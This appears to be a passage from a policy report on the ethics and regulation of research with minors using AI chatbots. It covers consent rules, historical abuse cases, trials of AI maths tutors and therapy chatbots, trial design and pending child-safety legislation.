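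The Commission went further than McCormick in one respect. It voted nine to two to accept slightly more than minimal risk for children with a disorder, even if the research would help only future patients. Robert Turtle, one of the dissenters, objected that sick children deserve more protection than healthy ones, not less. The other, Robert Cooke, warned that committees would disagree about what counted as a minor increase in risk, because the Commission had given no examples.

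### The American rules, category by category

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the recommendations with some changes in *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (1983). These rules (45 CFR 46 Subpart D) cover research that HHS conducts or supports. In 2000 Congress ordered similar protections for research that HHS regulates. The FDA issued parallel rules in 2001 (21 CFR 50 Subpart D) for studies of products such as drugs and medical devices.

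Under both sets of rules, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it begins. An IRB is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people. It can approve studies in the first three categories below but must refer studies in the fourth to the government.

| Category | What the board or government must find | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|
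| Minimal risk (46.404, 50.51) | The risk is no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations | One parent may be enough |
| Greater risk with a prospect of direct benefit (46.405, 50.52) | The expected benefit to the participants justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| Minor increase over minimal risk without direct benefit (46.406, 50.53) | The procedures resemble what participants already experience, and the study should yield vitally important knowledge about their disorder or condition | Both parents |
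| Referral to the government (46.407, 50.54) | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and is ethically sound; experts advise and the public can comment | Both parents |

Where the rules require permission from both parents, one parent's permission is enough if the other is dead, unknown, legally incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

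All four categories also require the assent of any minor who is capable of giving it. Assent means active agreement, so a student who silently goes along with the rest of the class has not assented. The Commission proposed asking children from age 7, but the final rules set no age and leave the board to consider maturity and psychological state. According to HHS guidance, adolescents who understand as well as adults should receive similar information. A minor's refusal normally prevails even if the parents agree. The main exception is a study offering an important direct benefit to the minor's health or well-being that is not available elsewhere.

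The definition of minimal risk is harder to apply to chatbots than to blood tests. A board should compare a homework assistant with something like an ordinary textbook or tutor, not with the worst chatbot on the market, because the Commission's original definition referred to the normal lives of healthy children. A common risk can still be a large one, even though a researcher could argue that whatever a chatbot does to American teenagers is part of daily life because most of them already use one. Krugman reasoned similarly about hepatitis.

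The EU's regulation on clinical trials is stricter in one way, because it has no category for research that carries slightly more than minimal risk. It allows research without direct benefit to the minor if the research helps the group the minor belongs to and adds only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. Researchers must also respect the refusal of a minor who can form an opinion. The UK's rules for medicine trials let people consent for themselves from age 16. Both sets of rules concern medicines, so a trial of a homework assistant would normally fall under a university's ethics review and general law instead.

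### Why boards judge each part of a study separately

The Commission held that a procedure's benefits can justify only the risks of that procedure and of any monitoring needed for its safety, because a researcher could otherwise use a beneficial treatment to excuse an unrelated risk. Suppose a new drug is likely to help children with severe asthma, and the researcher also wants to sample their spinal fluid out of scientific interest. The drug's benefits might outweigh the combined risks, but the children would get the same benefits without the sampling.

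The same reasoning applies to the invented homework assistant, whose operator might measure dependence by taking it away for a week and recording how distressed students become. The tutoring may help the students, but the week without it serves only the research. Most students would hardly mind, but one who confided in the assistant every night might. Healthy students have no disorder or condition that would bring them into the third category, so the board would have to find that the week involves no more than minimal risk.

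Questionnaires also need their own risk assessment. The Commission considered most of them minimal risk, but not those that cause serious anxiety or collect information that could hurt a child if it leaked, and questions about self-harm could do both.

### The lead paint study in Baltimore

Parental permission failed again in the 1990s, this time with a review board in place. Researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's medical centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted a cheaper way to reduce lead dust in old rental houses. They repaired three groups of houses to different degrees and compared them with houses they believed were already clear of lead paint and modern houses that had never contained it. They then measured lead in the dust and in the blood of young children who lived there.

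Two families sued. In *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001), the Maryland Court of Appeals said the consent forms did not clearly explain that the researchers would judge the repairs partly by how much lead built up in the children's blood. Tests found "hot spots" of lead dust in Ericka Grimes's home. Schwartz (2002), in *The Kennedy Krieger Case*, recounts that her mother did not learn of them until more than nine months after the researchers took the samples, by which time Ericka's blood lead level was already raised.

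The review board had provided little protection. It noticed that federal rules restricted using healthy children as a comparison group when they would gain nothing. It then advised the researchers to change the consent forms to suggest that these children would benefit by learning whether safe housing was enough to protect them. The court said the board had helped the researchers get around the rules.

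The court held that researchers can owe a duty of care to the children in a study, and that parents in Maryland cannot consent to research that offers their child no benefit and carries "any risk". Researchers protested that this would stop hundreds of studies, and two months later the court explained that by "any risk" it meant any risk beyond the minimal. In 2018 it ruled four to three that the institute had also owed a duty to another child who had lived in a study house, Lexis Legal News (2018) reported.

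There is a serious defence of the study, though it does not excuse the months-long delay in telling a mother about a known danger in her home. Schwartz, a Maryland assistant attorney general writing in a personal capacity, argues that the court was unjust to compare the study with notorious abuses such as the Nazi typhus experiments, and notes that it criticised the study before any trial had established the facts. About 95% of homes in the neighbourhoods where many of the institute's patients lived contained lead paint, so some children might otherwise have lived somewhere worse. The institute says that dust levels fell in all five groups of houses, and that most children's blood levels stayed the same or fell. On that account, children in the repaired houses had a reasonable prospect of direct benefit.

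Parents consented under pressure at Willowbrook and without important information in Baltimore. A board should therefore decide whether the risk is acceptable before anyone approaches a parent, and should not treat a parent's signature as evidence that it is.

### Three studies a board might consider

The first is a 12-week trial of the hypothetical homework assistant with 1,000 students aged 13 to 17, half of whom get access while the rest study as usual. A review board could probably approve it as minimal risk, with one parent's permission and each student's assent. General research rules exempt some studies of normal teaching methods from full review, but this trial should not qualify because it includes a new product with memory and questions about mental health.

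The simulated test results would affect the board's decision. If the 500 students with access behaved like other teenage chatbot users, about 94 of them would seek emotional support from the assistant at some point. At ten such conversations each per year, they would have about 216 in 12 weeks. An operator with only 500 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, which would mean one or two dangerous answers during the trial. If the operator had ruled out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the expected number of dangerous answers would be at most 0.002.

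The safeguards would be fairly simple. To avoid the kind of pressure Pappworth described, someone other than the students' own teacher should invite each student individually to take part, and the student's decision should not affect their grades. The comparison group should get the assistant after the trial if it proves useful. An independent person should be able to stop the trial early, for example if students with access start to fall behind.

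A study of a companion chatbot for lonely 14-year-olds is much harder to justify. If the chatbot encourages emotional attachment over several months, the risk is probably more than minimal. The study would then need to offer a prospect of direct benefit at least as good as that of the alternatives. Adult trials have not shown that chatbots relieve loneliness, and in one, texting another student worked better than the chatbot. Herington (2025), in *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Psychotherapy Chatbots in Pediatric Care*, also doubts that therapy chatbots are "better than nothing" for minors, since they may set back a child's interests and neglect the people around the child. Herington offers an argument rather than trial results, but it is a good reason not to assume a benefit.

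The company might try the third category instead. It would have to persuade the board that loneliness is a "condition", that the chatbot poses only a minor increase in risk, and that the knowledge is vitally important. The first claim is debatable, and the second would be hard to support for a product designed to form a lasting relationship.

A more cautious study could pass ethics review. Researchers might begin with 17-year-olds, limit use to 20 minutes a day for two weeks, switch off romantic role-play and compare the chatbot with texting a peer. They could also study adolescents who already use companion chatbots and help a random half of them cut down. This would provide some evidence about the effects of heavy use without introducing anyone to the product, although the researchers would have to watch for distress among those who cut down.

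The third study would test how an assistant responds to adolescents in crisis. A board should reject any version that deliberately upsets participants, or that leaves suicidal adolescents with only a chatbot to see what happens. Ramsey similarly objected that researchers at Willowbrook withheld gamma globulin even though they already knew it gave some protection.

An ethics board could approve a trial in which every participant gets prompt help from a clinician and a random half also use the assistant, if earlier evidence gives a real prospect of benefit. A clinician should follow the conversations as they happen and be able to take over. Before the trial, researchers could show written replies to adolescents who have recovered from a crisis and ask which ones would have made them contact someone. Depending on the participants and the questions, this earlier study might pose minimal risk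 or a minor increase over minimal risk.

Even a safe crisis trial would be unethical if its results could not answer the research question. Rose and Kummer criticise European regulators for requiring separate trials in adolescents with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer so rare at that age that the trials could never enrol enough patients. The crisis trial could have a similar problem if its endpoint were self-harm. It would need about 3,200 adolescents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in self-harm from 10% to 8% of participants. A smaller trial could measure whether participants speak to a clinician or another trusted adult within a day, which is more common, but this would be weaker evidence about eventual harm.

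### When asking a parent could do harm

A crisis study may need to understand adolescents who cannot safely ask a parent to sign a form, such as a boy whose father beats him. Subpart D lets a board waive parental permission when requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the participants, as with neglected or abused children. The board must substitute another protection, such as an independent advocate or someone who checks that each participant understands and agrees freely. The FDA's parallel rules have no equivalent provision.

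The Commission also considered adolescents who would avoid a study, for example on contraception or drug use, if their parents had to know. In many places, minors can consent to treatment for certain conditions on their own. If a study involves only such treatments or procedures, HHS does not count these minors as children for that study, and they can give their own consent. In California, for example, some minors can consent to outpatient counselling from age 12. But an experimental chatbot is not clearly counselling, so a company should not rely on such a law without legal advice.

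Requiring parental permission can also distort the results. If only adolescents with supportive parents join a crisis study, the assistant may appear to work well because the participants have somebody at home to turn to. That is a reason to consider waiving the requirement for some participants and giving each of them an advocate. A company should not get a waiver for the homework trial merely because it finds permission forms slow or unpopular.

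### When a conversation reveals danger

Researchers cannot promise complete confidentiality to a minor who may write about abuse or suicide. State laws require many professionals, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected child abuse, and some states require it of everyone. The Baltimore case also suggests that researchers who discover a danger may have a duty to act on it. A team that stores the conversations and reads them only after the trial could find a suicide plan three months too late to help.

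The protocol should state who reads worrying messages, how quickly, and whom they will contact. Participants need to know this before they assent. Some will then keep quiet, so the study may underestimate how often adolescents confide in the assistant. That is a real drawback, but secretly monitoring them would be worse, because they would not have assented to it.

When a filter flags a participant as being in serious danger, a clinician should normally speak to the adolescent before anyone tells the parents, unless a life is in immediate danger. If the parents are the source of the danger, the clinician should contact somebody else instead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants are in serious danger at some point, and the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It will raise 18 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. If every alert went straight to a parent, about 20 families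 would receive a frightening false alarm, and an adolescent who had written about violence at home could be put in more danger.

### Company experiments on live users

Most experiments that AI companies run on their own users fall outside these rules, because HHS does not support the experiments and the FDA does not regulate the products. The FDA might regulate a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but probably not a homework assistant. A university that takes part may require its own review, and a company can choose to follow the rules.

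A 2012 Facebook experiment shows how wide this gap is. The company changed the mix of positive and negative posts shown to nearly 700,000 users to see whether their own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but Cornell's review board decided it did not have to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. An AI company could likewise give a random half of its teenage users an assistant with a warmer voice and measure how much longer they use it.

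The Maryland court said in 2001 that it knew of no federal or state law imposing such conditions on all research. The next year Maryland passed a law that extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. It is less clear how far that law applies to an online experiment run by a company elsewhere. Companies also remain subject to consumer protection law and can face negligence claims if an experiment injures somebody.

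The current rules are hard to defend. A university with a federal grant would need approval to give 500 teenagers an assistant with a warmer voice, but a company could give it to millions without any outside review. If the voice is harmful, giving it to a random half of users first at least exposes fewer adolescents and makes the harm easier to detect. A sensible rule would therefore require independent review whenever companies change something that could affect a minor's safety, emotions or learning, whether or not they test it in an experiment first, so that the rule doesn't discourage experiments. Trivial changes, such as the colour of a button, would be exempt.

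### How research permission differs from COPPA consent

A parent who has agreed to an app's data practices has not given permission for research. With some exceptions, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services directed at children under 13, and operators that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information.

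The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025. Operators now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The agency has said that disclosure to train AI is not integral. The amended rule also counts voiceprints as personal information and bars operators from keeping children's data indefinitely, which matters for an assistant with voice and memory.

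But COPPA does not require a review board to weigh the risks of a study, or anyone to ask whether the child wants to take part. It also does not cover adolescents. A 15-year-old in the homework trial would need to assent and have a parent's permission, but COPPA would not require consent for her data. If the operator knowingly enrolled an 11-year-old, it would need his parent's permission for the research, his assent, and his parent's consent under COPPA. The form should keep these decisions separate, so that a parent can agree to the trial without also allowing another company to train its models on the child's conversations.

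## Trials with minors and what they have found

Several research teams have given minors an AI assistant and compared their results with those of similar students who studied as usual. The largest trials concern mathematics, so their results are useful to operators of homework assistants. Researchers know much less about how assistants affect minors' friendships, moods and independence.

### Learning mathematics

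*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two GPT-4 chatbots with high school students in Turkey. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that mostly asks guiding questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in Tennessee.

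| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison group | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 in grades 9–11 | Four 90-minute sessions, autumn 2023 | Textbook and notes | 17% lower with an ordinary chatbot; no significant difference with a tutor that gave hints |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 aged 13 or older, in 48 classrooms | Eight weeks, late 2025 | Usual lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
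| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in remedial mathematics, grades 6–8, 18 schools | Two school years, to spring 2026 | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher per school year |

The Turkish trial, described in Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, provides the clearest evidence of harm. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without any help. During practice, one group used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and a third used textbooks. The GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook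 group and the GPT Tutor group did about the same, so an operator that judged these products by completed homework would have overestimated how much both helped students learn.

It is less clear why GPT Base did harm. Most of its users asked for the answer, and it gave the right one only 51% of the time. They may have done badly because they skipped the practice, or because they copied wrong methods. GPT Tutor avoided both problems, since the researchers had also given it the correct solutions. Testing a third chatbot that gave full and correct answers would have separated the two explanations. The difference matters because assistants now make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would largely remove the harm if wrong answers caused it, but not if skipped practice did.

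The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had learned more. User satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that a homework assistant teaches anything. But the students had only four sessions to adjust, and some might have stopped copying after a term of bad exam marks.

The trial in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Teachers used Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons, with students sharing a device in pairs. The report equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but that assumes students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so an operator should not repeat the claim to American parents.

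Results also differed by grade behind the average. Students in grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while those in grade 7 scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than their comparison group. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more than weaker ones. The grade 7 figure comes from only 16 classrooms, and the usual methods tend to understate the uncertainty with so few. It does not prove that Gemini harmed the younger students, but an operator planning to sell an assistant to 13-year-olds should want to know whether the result would recur.

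The trial tested a lesson that a teacher planned and led, with Gemini as one component. Seeking direct answers accounted for only 5% of the conversation by volume, though it accounted for 25% in the first week. A student working alone at home the night before an essay is due may behave more like the students in Turkey.

Oreopoulos and Low found smaller gains, and could not show that the AI had produced them. The students practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Their scores rose about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. One possible reason is that students made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the typical student used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question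 or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or "idk".

Low use seems to be common. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, classrooms averaged about 15 hours of Gemini over the trial. The heavier use may partly explain the larger gain there, but the two trials also differed in their students, teachers and comparison groups, so we cannot tell how much of the gain it explains.

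Oreopoulos and Low also summarise some smaller trials. In eleven schools in Ghana, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In five British secondary schools, students did at least as well when an AI drafted a tutor's messages as when a human tutor wrote them. An expert checked each draft before sending it, which no operator could afford to do for 200,000 students.

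Together, these trials make it plausible that an assistant can help minors learn mathematics, at least when it withholds answers and a teacher makes sure students use it. They give no reason to assume that minors can also learn from an assistant they use alone, or from one that helps them with essays.

### Friendship, mood and dependence

In *I am here for you*, the best-known experiment on how a chatbot should talk to young people, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and their children aged 11 to 15. Participants read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, but did not talk to a chatbot themselves. In both conversations, the student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, saying that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it used a transparent style, pointing out that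 AI has no feelings and referring to what many students experience.

Of the young people who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents also preferred the relational style, but less strongly, by 53.4% to 28.8%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the young people rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.62 and to the transparent one at 2.83. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like and more trustworthy.

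The young people rated the relational chatbot's helpfulness at 4.29 and the transparent one's at 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed about equally helpful, and the difference was not significant in their statistical model. With this many participants, though, it would be clearly significant in a simple comparison of the averages. Operators who use the transparent style to make a chatbot less intimate may therefore also make it less useful.

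Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, by about half a standard deviation, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety, though their parents did not rate them as significantly more depressed. This suggests that the adolescents most attracted to such a chatbot may be the ones with the least support elsewhere, so a trial needs to follow them separately. The survey does not show that a warm chatbot harms anxious adolescents, because nobody used one. It took about 15 minutes, and a preference formed in that time may not predict how someone feels after three months of daily conversation.

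*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a mental health chatbot with 141 outpatients aged 13 to 17 at a children's hospital in Virginia. Half used the chatbot, a version of the Woebot app called W-GenZD, for four weeks. The others attended four one-hour video sessions of group cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

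This was a noninferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Before it began, the researchers set the largest acceptable difference at 2 points on a 24-point depression questionnaire. The chatbot group ended 0.67 points better off, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.30 points better to 0.82 points worse, so the chatbot met the standard for noninferiority.

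The trial has several limitations. It had no untreated group, and people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, so both treatments could have been equally ineffective. The hospital had also shortened its therapy course from six sessions to four to match the app. The researchers excluded adolescents who had attempted suicide in the previous year or had a plan to do so. Several of the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes the app.

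W-GenZD follows a script. It analyses what the user types but does not compose its own replies as ChatGPT does, so it cannot generate a new, dangerous answer. An earlier pilot, *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, compared a similar app with a waiting list over 12 weeks. When the company added generative AI, it tested the new version only on adults, for two weeks and with no follow-up, according to *Safety and User Experience*. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated a chatbot based on GPT-4o with artificial users and clinicians, but not yet with patients.

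Combining the existing trials does not fill the gap. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 trials and found that chatbots reduced distress by about 0.35 standard deviations. But the participants described as "adolescents and young adults" were mostly aged 15 to 39, and the results for generative chatbots were inconclusive.

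There seems to be no published randomized trial in which minors used a generative companion chatbot. Long trials of any chatbot's effects on minors' loneliness or dependence also seem to be missing, so nobody can yet tell a parent from trial evidence whether a year of use is good or bad for a 14-year-old's social life. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* found that randomized trials are more common for therapeutic chatbots, while research on companions relies more on interviews and observation. Operators have nevertheless offered minors conversation, memory and voice for years.

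### How many students a trial needs

Suppose the operator of the invented homework assistant wants to know whether it changes test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat less than the gain in Sierra Leone. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. If chance assigns students one by one to two equal groups, each group needs about

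2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

students, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.2, the result is about 392 students per group.

A trial that assigns whole classes needs many more students than one that assigns students individually, because classmates share a teacher and a timetable and their scores tend to be similar. The operator multiplies the number of students by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, the same correction as for near-identical test conversations. Here *m* is the class size and *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.1, the operator needs 3.4 times as many students.

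| Effect to detect | How chance assigns students | Students per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | One by one | 392 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | In classes of 25 | 1,330 |
| 0.07 standard deviations, as in Tennessee | One by one | 3,200 |
| 0.07 standard deviations, as in Tennessee | In classes of 25 | 10,900 |
| A serious harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | One by one | 235,000 |

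The 1,000-student trial that a review board might approve could therefore reliably detect an effect of 0.2 if it randomly assigned individual students, but only effects of about 0.33 or more if it assigned whole classes. Assigning students in groups also reduced precision in Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI analysed the scores of 1,423 students. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, roughly as wide as it would have been with 300 students assigned individually.

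The invented assistant is an app for use at home, so the operator can assign individual accounts and avoid most of this problem, although some students without access will use a friend's account. A mathematics test before the trial also helps. If its scores correlate at 0.7 with scores at the end, adjusting for them cuts the number of students needed by about half.

Detecting small effects on mood also requires large trials. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that chatbot conversations left people lonelier in a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, whereas the smaller adult trials found no difference. A trial with two groups of 6,000 can detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which a trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss.

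A regulator should never accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety without asking how large a difference the trial could rule out. If an operator's trial had 500 students in each group and found the same average loneliness in both, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 0.12 standard deviations in each direction, which would be fairly reassuring. With 50 students in each group, it would extend about 0.4 standard deviations, and the result would mean very little.

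A trial needs enough vulnerable students to measure the effect on them separately. If one student in five has an anxiety disorder or little support at home, a trial with 392 students per group will include only about 78 such students in each group. To detect an effect of 0.2 among them, the operator would have to enrol about 1,960 students per group or deliberately recruit more vulnerable students.

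### Choosing a comparison

Oreopoulos and Low could not isolate Khanmigo's contribution because the students who had it also had Khan Academy's exercises, and many students in the comparison group used other software. A third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo would have made this possible. The trial instead tests whether a school district should replace its current remedial lessons with the combined package, which the district might reasonably care about more.

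The natural comparison for the homework assistant is whatever students do now, and many already use an ordinary chatbot. The operator can't realistically forbid this use, so it should record it. If half of the comparison group uses a chatbot that works just as well, the measured benefit will be half as large, and the trial will need four times as many students to detect it.

Memory and voice need a separate comparison. The trial could turn each feature on or off at random, independently for each student, so that half have memory and half have voice. It could then test both features with the same 784 students, provided neither feature changes the other's effect. If the operator wants to claim that the assistant comforts lonely students, it also needs a group that texts a fellow student, as in the trial reported by UBC Psychology.

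### Measuring use, and measuring after it ends

The Turkish students' scores looked excellent only while they had the chatbot. Every trial of a homework assistant should therefore test students without it, both at the end of the trial and some months later. Oreopoulos and Low could not tell whether the first year's gains survived the summer, because the gains were too small to trace. Longer follow-up is also feasible for social effects. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study that measured loneliness after one, three and five months. If the operator has promised the assistant to the comparison group, the operator should provide it only after the final test, so that the groups can still be compared.

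The operator also needs to record how much each student used the assistant, but comparing heavy users with light ones would be as misleading here as in the adult trials. The safest analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares all students randomly chosen to be offered the assistant, including those who never opened it, with all students who were not.

The Tennessee trial shows why an analysis should include every student assigned to a programme, even those who leave. Students left the remedial classes once their scores improved. If Oreopoulos and Low had followed only those who stayed, they would have dropped the students who had benefited most and made the programme look worse. They kept everyone in the analysis and found a gain of 0.084 standard deviations in the second year. Since only about 61% of the assigned students were taking part at any time, they estimated that the gain for a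 full participant was 0.084 / 0.61, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

Both figures are legitimate. The lower one estimates the effect of a district offering the programme, and the higher one estimates the effect on students who stay in it. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, chose the higher one, calling 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He also stresses that Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial. That independence is valuable, but a company can still pick the result it likes best after an independent trial.

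### Registration, independence and stopping early

Registration makes that kind of choice easier to notice. Before a trial begins, researchers publish their main endpoint, planned subgroups and method of analysis. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register used mainly by economists, has an entry for the Sierra Leone trial. Google and Fab AI had planned separate results for five areas of mathematics, but acknowledge in their report that they dropped these because the tests contained too few questions on each. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's state examination as a second main endpoint. Those results are not yet available, so their conclusion could change.

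Google and Fab AI hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. That protects the scores from bias, but Google staff helped analyse and interpret them. The operator of the invented assistant should also give an outside team all the data and the right to publish whatever it finds.

A trial with minors also needs rules for stopping early. Gleason and colleagues had clinicians on call around the clock, and a coordinator telephoned parents every two weeks. When the app detected worrying language, it listed helplines and asked whether the adolescent was in crisis. If the adolescent said yes, the app alerted a clinician, who contacted the parents. Answering no did not trigger that alert, which is a weakness because some people in danger will deny it.

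For the homework assistant, an independent committee could check the results after four and eight weeks. It should set a stricter threshold than the usual 5% for these early results, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% threshold, a harmless product has about a 14% chance of crossing it at least once. The committee may reasonably require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than to declare success.

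The operator should act on some events without waiting for statistics. If the assistant tells even one student how to hide self-harm, the operator should suspend it until someone has found out why. A lower average test score after four weeks, by contrast, could easily be due to chance.

### What a trial cannot settle before release

Any realistic trial would be too small to detect rare harms. To detect an increase from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 students, the operator would need about 470,000 students in total, more than twice the 200,000 users it expects in its first year. Even then, it would be comparing roughly 24 cases with 47. The operator therefore has to rely on monitoring after release for such harms.

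Trials also have difficulty detecting harms that develop slowly. If an agreeable assistant gradually leaves adolescents with less practice at handling disagreements, a 12-week trial may not detect the effect, and waiting for a long enough trial would keep a useful product from students for years. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because adolescents with supportive parents are probably more likely to take part.

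A trial of about 1,000 students before release is still useful. It can show whether students learn more or less with the assistant than without it, whether their average mood or time with friends changes noticeably, and how they use the product. The operator advertises better learning as the reason to buy the assistant, so it is reasonable to expect evidence of it.

### Whether the product will be out of date

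Companies may object, with some justification, that their product will have changed before a trial ends. Google replaced the model behind Gemini six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the results on June 9, 2026, eight months after the first lesson. The researchers deliberately allowed the update because ordinary schools would have received it too. Their result therefore applies to Gemini as a service that keeps changing, and nobody can say how much each model contributed.

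Some findings should still apply when the model changes because they concern how students respond to a design feature. GPT-4's errors in 2023 are weak evidence about current assistants, but students with a deadline still have a reason to ask for the answer. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo in January 2026 so that it opened automatically beside each exercise. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it, so students' reluctance to ask for help may persist even as the software changes.

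Neugnot-Cerioli lists other design choices that companies find difficult, such as how human an assistant should seem, how often it should remind users that it is not a person, and whether to limit the length of conversations. Trials could test all of these, and one operator's results could be useful to others.

A finding about a feature may not hold for a newer model. A more capable model might make full answers less harmful, because they are correct and well explained, or more harmful, because students no longer have any reason to check them. The Turkish trial needed only four sessions, so an operator could repeat that kind of comparison with a new model within a school term. How often an assistant gives dangerous replies depends much more on the model itself, so the operator has to repeat its simulated tests with each new model.

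## Rules for approving a release or an update

Somebody has to decide whether an operator's test and trial results are good enough. Legislators can ban certain products for minors, require approval from an outside body, make operators assess their own products and document the results, or let operators release what they like and hold them liable for harm. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots and several federal ones, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF is a Washington technology policy think tank that opposes most of the stricter proposals.

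### Banning some products for minors

Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to judge test results. The best-known proposal is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which Republican Josh Hawley leads with Democrat Richard Blumenthal and others. It would bar minors from AI companions and require every companion user to prove their age with more than a typed birth date. Each violation could cost an operator up to $250,000. An operator could not win an exemption by showing in a trial that its product was safe. Blumenthal told the Judiciary Committee that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office.

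The ban could cover more chatbots than its name suggests. The definition of an AI companion includes a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The invented homework assistant might meet that definition if it comforted a student who writes that she hates herself. Its operator would then have to shut out the students it built the product for, or make the assistant turn such messages away, which could leave an adolescent without help. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad. According to Roll Call, a committee amendment did narrow the bill by limiting age verification to companion chatbots, leaving out more general models.

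California nearly adopted a similar rule in 2025. AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators could still have offered minors a chatbot that was incapable of those harms, so the bill was narrower than the ban on companion chatbots for everyone under 18 that ITIF describes. But few operators could have shown that their chatbot qualified. Running 300,000 tests without a failure only rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 100,000, and a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations is still capable of failing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use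 of such products, and promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to restrict AI chatbots for minors, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports. The bill would forbid AI companions to flatter minors, imply a relationship with them or suggest that the AI is human, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Governor Kathy Hochul has until late December to sign or reject it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

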